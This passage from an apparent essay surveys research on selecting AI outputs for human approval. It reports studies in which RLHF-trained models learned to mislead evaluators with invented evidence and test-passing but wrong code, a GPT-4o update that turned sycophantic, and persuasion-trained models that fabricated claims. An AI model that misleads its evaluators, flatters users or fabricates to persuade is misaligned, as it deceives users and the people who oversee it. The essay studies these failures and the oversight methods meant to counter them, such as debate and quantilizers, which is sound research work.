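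This reply places the fault more firmly in the selection process than any of the others do. Whether a process is faulty depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, so it can be faulty even when its actual choice was excellent. Some processes that select for approval are not faulty by this test. If residents study the plans and change their votes when they hear about the flooding, a simple vote responds to reasons because the voters do.

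People disagree about what counts as a reason. Some readers see length as a sign of thoroughness, while others consider it irrelevant. One resident thinks a plan's effect on property prices is a reason to support it, while another thinks that effect is a reason for the council to ignore her neighbours. If a reason for a policy is just whatever people accept as one, the collapse objection applies to reasons too. The test is easier to defend for reasons that depend on facts, such as whether the land floods, and for features that everyone involved agrees are irrelevant.

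### Giving up the charge

For some questions, the remaining option is to accept that approval and quality are the same thing and stop treating approval as suspect. If an ice cream company tries 100 flavours on a large random sample of its customers and sells the one they most enjoy eating, it is hard to say what further quality the company could have missed. A customer who learns how the company chose the flavour has no reason to enjoy it less.

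Even for ice cream, the concession holds only under three conditions. The sample has to be large, or the winner will disappoint other customers as the publisher's draft did. Customers have to rate the ice cream they will actually get, rather than its name or photograph. And enjoyment has to be the only thing that matters, which it isn't if the winning recipe makes people ill.

Few policy disputes meet these conditions. Whether a tax is fair may have no answer beyond what people would accept on suitable terms, but their opinion of it usually depends on beliefs about who will pay and what the money will do. An economist can check those beliefs without a theory of fairness. If a campaign kept the slogan that tested best, and it won support by giving voters the wrong idea of who would pay, she can show that their approval rested on a mistake by examining what the slogan led them to believe, which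 is a test of content.

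## What has been observed when AI outputs are selected for human approval?

Researchers can test whether selecting for approval also selects mistakes. They train or select a system for approval, then use questions with known answers to count how often people accept its wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran one of the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

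### More approval without more correct answers

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answers. The researchers gave the model the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and it had to pick one and argue for it. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Each problem came with about 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

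Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes for human ratings. For the reading task, they tried a "task-specific" reward model, trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a "general" one, trained on data from a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they first observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59. Those verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but with actual correctness at only 0.49.

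Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
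|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

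The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only one wrong option, so the model argued for the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. The new arguments were much more convincing.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The increase in mistakes was also spread across most evaluators, with between 71% and 90% doing worse on the trained model's outputs, depending on the set-up.

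The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself halfway through an argument. After training, it still invented evidence, but in support of its answer. In one example, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was right. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's attempt at the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators could easily find the error in it.

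### What could the judge see?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. They had planned to build on it, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced the problem to the code. During training on the reading task, the model received only the first 480 or so tokens of each story. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, without any of the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it.

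Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the small decline in the original experiment was fragile even when the stories were shortened.

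Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because human judges often have limited information too. Their critics answer that the paper never mentions these restrictions and presents its training as standard. That complaint is fair, but the two experiments are useful together. Both used a reward model's approval as the training target. The system became more persuasive but no more accurate when the reward model had no access to the evidence, whereas accuracy rose by 23 points when it had access. We would expect this from the optimizer's curse, since selection favours errors most where outputs are hard to judge.

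The replication doesn't refute all of the original finding. It covered only one of the three set-ups, and nobody repeated the human study. The corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers may have become more convincing even though there were fewer of them. In the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit, rather than any pressure to fool people, could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that task.

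### The same training aimed at correctness

An appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper describes a more informative comparison, in which they repeated the training but rewarded the model only for being right. In the reading task it had to choose the right answer, and in the programming task its program had to pass all the tests instead of the two easiest. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

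Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose far less than under the approval-based rewards. So the increase in misleading answers came from what the reward selected for, not from reinforcement learning itself or from training on these problems.

Programming gives the cleanest comparison because both versions of the training rewarded a program for passing tests and differed only in the number of tests. Passing the two easiest tests is a good proxy for satisfying a busy reviewer, and selecting for it produced programs that did satisfy such reviewers.

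In the reading task, the approval-based reward depended on the argument, but the correctness reward depended only on the answer, so training on correctness did not reward the model for arguing well, whether its answer was right or wrong. Evaluators found many of this model's explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. Some of the reduction in misleading answers therefore came from worse arguments overall. A developer who wants people to recognise correct answers would have to select for more than correctness.

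### How quality changes as selection gets stronger

These experiments compare a system before and after training, which reveals little about when quality stopped improving. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tracked quality throughout the process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected outputs using the small models and scored them with the large one. As selection got stronger, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score typically rose, levelled off and then fell.

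For best-of-N, they fitted the gain in the large model's score with the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. When selection is light, the first term dominates and quality rises. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far out and corresponds to four times the divergence. The divergence for best-of-N is approximately ln N − (N − 1)/N. If quality peaked at ten candidates, the formula would put it back where it started at about 740. Someone who had seen quality improve steadily from two candidates to ten might easily assume that a few hundred would do better still.

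Increasing the small models' size and training data raised the curves' peaks. But quality was defined as the large model's verdict, so the curves show only where the small models failed to imitate it, not any weakness shared by the large and small models.

More recent experiments show that the initial rise isn't guaranteed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on a reward model whose builders had corrupted half of its preference labels. Using it to choose the best of N answers did no better than picking at random, yet the reward model's own scores kept rising with N. This is an extreme case, since labels this corrupted contain little or no useful information. At the other extreme, the corrected reading experiment produced a large improvement in accuracy. The shape of the curve depends on how much information the judge has and how heavy-tailed its errors are, but the score used for selection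 rose in all these cases.

### Pleasing users

People also rate outputs on how satisfied they feel, so vague or evasive language can score well. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, counting four habits: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, "weasel words" that avoid commitment, and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. In a simulated marketplace, all four habits became much more frequent. Paltering especially limits how far a reader can rely on checking content, because a fact-checker who took each sentence separately would find nothing false.

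In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing doubtful ideas. In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

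OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. These users hadn't supplied the training ratings, but they also missed the sycophancy, as one would expect if most users share a weakness for flattery. Some expert testers, who were judging the replies in a different frame of mind, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead.

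The episode shows that selecting for users' approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that changes that each looked harmless may have caused the problem in combination. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they distinguish this from training on paid annotators' ratings, which Wen and colleagues set out to imitate. Annotators have instructions to look for mistakes, while users may give a thumbs-up only because an answer pleased them.

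### Competing for an audience

Advertisers and campaigners have even less reason than chatbot developers to care whether approval is deserved. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three markets in which messages compete for an audience. A model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. It wrote two versions of each message, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

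They did this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, and had GPT-4o check the messages for misleading or harmful content. The table gives their results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the untrained one in 55% of direct comparisons.

| Model and market | Gain with the audience | Type of problem | Messages with it, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
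| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8%, 5.5% |

In a typical example, the trained model's pitch for a watch case said the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The untrained model's pitch hadn't named a material. In another example, the trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. After training, both models also used populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour in posts more often.

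El and Zou's summary makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained Llama 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The summary's election figures also combine results from two models. The percentages are relative increases from low starting points. Qwen's largest increase in misrepresentation, 57%, amounts to about five more pitches per thousand.

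Two results in the table don't fit the idea that the models gained approval through falsehoods. Llama's posts won more approval while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular. The untrained model is also an imperfect baseline, because fine-tuning a model even on randomly chosen messages of its own could make it more careless. Training another copy on the losing messages would show how much of the change comes from selection.

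The gains in popularity with the simulated audience carried over, at least in part, to real people. People who compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

### Persuasion by any means

A stronger effect appears when the system is rewarded for changing someone's mind. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in 1,121 cases based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, and the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

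On new cases with a juror who began at 10%, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six. Fabrication was most common when the juror was hard to persuade. After training, nearly every case presented to the juror who began at 10% contained some, compared with 73% of cases when training and testing used a juror who began at 50%. The models also fabricated more when the researchers moved them to other settings, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

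Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 attempts at persuasion to see which tactics went with success, adjusting for the strength of each case and the model's instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to update its beliefs were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, but so were some respectable ones, including logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, and training increased whatever was effective and easy to find.

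The researchers also tested whether the models knew that their claims were false, by asking them whether each fabricated claim was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising fabrications, including ones from earlier in training, and they did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial. Meanwhile, their new fabrications became more blatant. A model trained this way may mislead people partly because it loses track of the evidence, which supports the idea that selection can produce misleading outputs without an intention to deceive.

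Changing the reward helped, and the best balance of persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the models to detect fabrications was not always enough, presumably because a model that can recognise a lie may still learn to tell it if lying is rewarded. The juror and the judge of honesty were copies of the same AI model, so the experiment shows what persuades that model and which of its faults it can find. People might be harder or easier to fool.

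### What persuades people

Studies suggest that human audiences often can't penalise inaccuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a very large experiment. One of its methods used a reward model to select, at each turn, the candidate reply predicted to be most persuasive, which is best-of-N with persuasion as the score. The study found that training and instructions could make AI systems considerably more persuasive, and that the methods that did so also tended to make the systems' claims less accurate.

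*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing AI systems with skilled people. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for ordinary people. In a separate test, an AI system raised about 15 pence more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did for every pound that participants could give away.

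This study can't show what selection does to an AI system, because its AI systems were instructed to provide information and weren't trained to persuade for the study. It does include a selection experiment on people. Before the main study, 1,154 people competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to continue. Those who continued moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for unselected people. They also had higher pay, more notice and hours of practice, which may account for some of the difference.

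In the study, AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of AI systems and people, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how much of what they heard was false (0.05). False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

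These are correlations, and persuasive systems could have differed in other ways. But if they are roughly right, selecting outputs that change people's minds neither favors nor penalizes accuracy much. Accuracy then depends on what is easiest to produce. True claims may be easy to produce for a system that knows a subject well. In these experiments, some AI systems were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

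When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had shrunk from 7.3 to almost nothing. Because the effect of people's arguments faded at least as quickly as that of the AI system's, the decline is a poor guide to which arguments had been misleading.

### What does an opponent change?

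In all the studies so far, a single advocate tries to win approval. The results change when someone argues the other side. The earlier example, in which argument strengths are centred on 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, shows why.

Suppose an advocate defends a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and a judge accepts the claim if the argument's strength exceeds 0.5. If the advocate writes only one draft, the judge is right 69% of the time. If the advocate submits the best of 20 drafts and the judge doesn't know it, nearly every argument exceeds 0.5 and she is right only 50% of the time. If she knew, she could raise her threshold to about 2.3 and be right 84% of the time.

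If two advocates argued for opposite answers and a judge sided with the stronger argument, she would be right 76% of the time if each advocate wrote one draft. She would be right 91% of the time if each submitted the best of 20, even if she didn't know how many drafts there were. Selection inflates the strength of both arguments by the same amount on average, so the inflation cancels out. The best of 20 drafts also varies less in strength than a single draft, which makes the advantage of arguing for the correct answer easier to see.

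This works only if the advocates are evenly matched. When the one defending the false answer picks from 20 drafts and the other has only one, the judge is right just 22% of the time. The best arguments for the true answer also have to be stronger than those for the false one. If they are equally strong, more selection on both sides doesn't make the judge more accurate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues found that judges were more often right when they heard more persuasive debaters. Two AI debaters who could read a passage defended opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't read the passage chose between them. The questions came from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive partly by best-of-N, keeping the draft most likely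 to win over a judge, whether or not it defended the right answer. Both AI and human judges also did better with debate than with one-sided advice from a single AI "consultant".

This is the clearest evidence against distrusting all outputs selected for being convincing. The selection brought out the truth even though truth was not a criterion. Besides the opponent, though, the judges had the help of a tool that marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the passage. Without it, both sides might have competed by inventing quotations, as the models in one-sided training did.

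*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier study by Julian Michael and colleagues, used both people and AI systems as debaters. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers compared the human debaters with the less skilled AI ones and found that greater skill made debates more informative but consultants more misleading. This matches the example above, where more drafts raised the judge's accuracy with two advocates and lowered it with one.

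Other results are weaker. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues had AI models judge debates on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges did better with debate than with a single consultant who might be arguing for either side. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed. So adding an opponent seems to make persuasion less dangerous fairly consistently, but it seems to help the judge mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

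In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues used an opponent during training on school mathematics. They trained a small "verifier" to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepted. Each round gave the verifier new examples of convincing mistakes to learn from. By the end, the verifier was harder to fool. People working under time pressure were better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

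Selecting the helpful prover for approval as well as correctness made its work easier for people to judge. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder to follow, much as it left answers poorly explained in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Selecting for what convinces a judge can therefore be valuable if something else ensures that only correct outputs are rewarded. Here, an answer key did that, but nobody has one for most political questions.

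### Which results isolate selection?

To attribute a change in quality to selection for approval, researchers have to vary what a process selects for, or how hard it selects, while keeping everything else the same. Among the training experiments, the one in Wen and colleagues' appendix comes closest, particularly for programming, where only the set of rewarded tests changed, while the model, problems and human judges stayed the same. Wei and colleagues also changed the reward, by adding a penalty for dishonest tactics, but their best results combined the penalty with new instructions and demonstrations. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment still selected for approval but changed what the judge could see, along with the model and its instructions. The 23-point gain in accuracy therefore can't be attributed entirely to showing the judge full stories, but their run with shortened stories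 suggests that most of it can.

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so it isolates the effect of selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted curves for best-of-N, but they measured quality by another model's ratings. Khan and colleagues combined best-of-N with known answers and human judges, and found that selection helped, but their judges saw arguments for both sides. The missing experiment would have people choose the most convincing of N one-sided answers to questions with known answers, and would repeat this with larger N. People would have to read thousands of candidates per question to find the rare outputs that worry Armstrong.

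## How much selection makes an output suspect, and what can a reader do about it?

Researchers in these experiments deliberately selected outputs for approval, but nearly everything people read has won somebody's approval. Publishers choose textbooks over other manuscripts, referees recommend scientific papers, and honest speakers try out their speeches on friends and cut the parts their friends dislike. If selection for approval makes an output suspect, all of these are suspect, so the thesis seems too broad.

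A defender of the thesis can answer that suspicion should grow with selection pressure, meaning how strongly a process favours high scores. A textbook that beat a dozen other manuscripts has been through much less selection than a slogan that beat 10,000 others. The kind of problem may also change as pressure grows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, starting with the mild regressional variant and followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, a reader of lightly selected writing mostly needs to worry about ordinary overrating. She needs a way to measure the pressure before she can use this answer.

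### Measuring selection pressure

The simplest measure of selection is the number of times the process halved the field of candidates. Each halving counts as one bit, so choosing the best of N drafts applies log₂ N bits of selection. A writer who picks the best of ten drafts applies about 3.3 bits, and a company that picks the best of 1,000 applies about 10.

Since choosing among N drafts makes any text at most N times as likely to appear, log₂ N is also the most that selection can favour any one text. The KL divergence from the original distribution instead averages the logarithm of this increase over the texts that win. Researchers usually give it in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and for best-of-N they have often used the formula given earlier,

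ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence and is not always exact. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the selector prefers 1. The best of a thousand answers is just a 1, which the model would have given half the time anyway, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice, as with essays. If no essay has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, its error is at most 0.002 nats for N = 1,000.

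| Candidates (N) | Bits applied (log₂ N) | Divergence in nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.2 |

Writers rarely produce ten complete drafts. Suppose one writes two versions of each of 20 paragraphs and keeps whichever version her test readers prefer. If the score of the whole text is the sum of the paragraphs' scores, she has found the best of about a million combinations, or 20 bits of selection, by writing 40 paragraphs. But the combinations share paragraphs, so they differ less than a million separate drafts would. If the paragraphs' scores follow independent bell curves, her text scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the same as the best of 100 separate drafts. The divergence reflects this similarity better than the number of bits does, at 3.9 nats for her text and 3.6 for the best of 100.

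Selection through training on ratings is harder to measure because there is no N to count. A developer can estimate the divergence by comparing the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same outputs, but most readers can't. The estimate also leaves out any selection that came before the original model, for example if its training text included many popular posts.

Equal divergences don't mean equal gains in approval, either. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N gained more approval than reinforcement learning for the same divergence. The earlier example with heavy-tailed scores showed that a model can gain a lot of approval with almost no divergence, so a small divergence is reassuring only if enormous scores are impossible or extremely rare.

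### Pressure towards what?

A textbook that has gone through ten editions may have undergone more selection than an advertising slogan, yet most people would trust the textbook more. Choosing the most approved of 1,000 outputs applies about ten bits of selection. If approval and quality follow a joint bell curve, the chosen output's expected quality is 2.92 standard deviations above average when the correlation between the two is 0.9, but only 0.65 when it is 0.2.

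The answer to the proves-too-much objection therefore depends partly on what the evaluators could detect. Students complain about exercises that don't work, and the author corrects them in the next edition, so the selection of a textbook's exercises partly favours correct ones. Voters who like a slogan may never find out whether it was accurate. An honest speech falls somewhere in between, depending on whether the speaker's friends told her which parts were wrong or only which parts were dull.

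This makes the thesis more plausible but less distinctive, because a reader has to find out how strongly people selected and how well they could judge before she knows whether to raise or lower her opinion of the output.

### Companies that choose which chatbot to enter

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Its operators use the votes to give each model a score s. The scores imply that model A beats model B with probability

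1/(1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)),

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies were testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels. They traced 27 of the models tested from January to March 2025 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. The public leaderboard didn't list the anonymous models' scores, so a company could test many variants and release the one that voters liked best. Choosing the best of 27 variants amounts to 4.8 bits of selection, but someone looking at the leaderboard would have seen only the winner's score. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta released its top scorer.

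Both sides in the dispute that followed had something at stake. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy was not secret, because it had published the policy in March 2024.

The researchers had also tried multiple submissions themselves. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Even so, a company that always published the higher of two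 such scores would gain about six points on average from luck alone.

The two sides disagree much more about the effect of many tests. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the simulation only draws numbers from a bell curve whose standard deviation the researchers chose. That choice largely determines the result, since the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. In LMArena's own simulation, where all the variants are identical, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

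The simulations differ partly because they measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from LMArena, separates choosing a variant that voters really prefer from choosing one that was lucky with its votes. It considers choosing the preferred variant harmless, since a benchmark is supposed to help people find the best model. The advantage from lucky votes fades as new votes come in after release, because the new voters act as held-out evaluators.

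New votes remove luck from the score, but they come from the same kind of people as the old ones. If voters tend to overrate long or flattering answers, a company that tests 27 variants can find the one that benefits most from this bias, and that variant's score will stay high when new votes come in. LMArena's claim that any non-trivial gain has to come from a substantial improvement in the model is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement.

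Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a model can adapt to this kind of contest without improving much in general. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions designed to resemble the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would do. Counting variants can also understate the pressure, because a company that trains on the site's data has adapted its model before it submits any.

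Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased variants and get the results privately. If a company then releases one, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants the company tested.

### Taking something good enough

Whoever runs a search can also reduce the selection pressure. Armstrong, who devised the marketing worlds, recommends deciding what would be acceptable and choosing at random among the options that qualify. When a commenter suggested taking the first acceptable option instead, Armstrong agreed it was better than his own proposal of searching a limited number of worlds for the best one.

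If options arrive in random order, the first acceptable one is as likely to be good as a random pick from all the acceptable ones, no matter how many the searcher rejected first. If 1% of options are acceptable, either method makes any option at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from the whole pool, even if the pool contains billions. Picking the best of N options has no such limit unless N is fixed.

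Armstrong accepts that a search can also be too small, because good worlds are rare too. In one of his examples, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10¹⁰² random worlds would then find about 100 acceptable ones, with only a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of including a dangerous one. But the safe number depends on how rare each kind is, which nobody knows for possible futures.

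He also suggests searching only realistic worlds. If people make 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are about 33 million possible futures, probably too few to include a marketing world. He adds the condition that none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself tries to impress the inspectors.

A commenter under Armstrong's post argued that his case depends on an unstated assumption. Suppose the inspectors would accept every world in some set, and that within this set, how good a world looks is unrelated to how good it is. The world that looks best is then, on average, as good as a random one from the set. Armstrong had argued that the best-looking world is probably not the best one, but this doesn't make it worse than average.

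Another participant replied that seeming good and being good may be positively correlated among ordinary worlds but negatively correlated among those that already look excellent, because further gains in appearance require giving up something else. The journalist who ran out of idle hours was in this position. The critic accepted that this often happens in human affairs, where people have already optimised most things, but said that a searcher who relaxes her demands on appearance gets more of another quality only if something else favours that quality.

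The critic also suggested that people who imagine a random acceptable world may be imagining a plausible one, and plausible futures tend to be ones that people worked to bring about. The random choice then benefits from those people's values. This seems right, and it means that choosing at random is only as safe as the source of the options. Picking at random from a set of acceptable essays is probably fine if conscientious writers wrote them, but it still yields propaganda if propagandists did.

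### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised a precise rule for choosing at random among good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work on these "quantilizers", which she presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities under γ.

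If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

It follows that for any cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% therefore has at most 100 times the expected harm of acting at random from γ, even if nobody can say what the harm is. This is useful for hidden flaws because the designer doesn't have to recognise them. Taylor also showed that no rule that guarantees this limit, however harmful each action is, gets a higher expected utility. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, it would break the limit whenever that action was the only harmful one.

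In the pool where one output in 10,000 is a marketing output, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% returns a marketing output one time in 100, and its pick has an expected quality of about 2.3. The best of 10,000 has an expected quality of −1.9. But this comparison overstates the benefit of choosing at random, because best-of-10,000 applies twice as many bits of selection. The best of 100 is also a marketing output about 1% of the time, and its expected quality is nearly as high, at 2.18. In this example, most of the benefit comes from selecting less and only a little from choosing at random.

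The fraction q still has to suit the pool. Expected quality peaks at about 2.5 when the quantilizer picks from the top 0.3%. If it picks from the top 0.01%, almost every option is a marketing output, and expected quality falls to −5, which is worse than the best of 10,000. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of how to choose an acceptable level of risk and where a trusted base distribution would come from. If the base is a chatbot that developers trained on approval, the limit applies only to the selection added afterwards.

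MIRI also says that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences, and when they make repeated choices. If a system writes ten paragraphs and picks each from the top 10% of its options, it can make a particular text up to ten billion times as likely as it would be without selection. The limit applies to the whole text only if the system ranks and chooses whole texts.

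*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, Carey wanted a one-legged robot to hop forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards, and a system that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers imitated only the human attempts at each task that earned the highest rewards.

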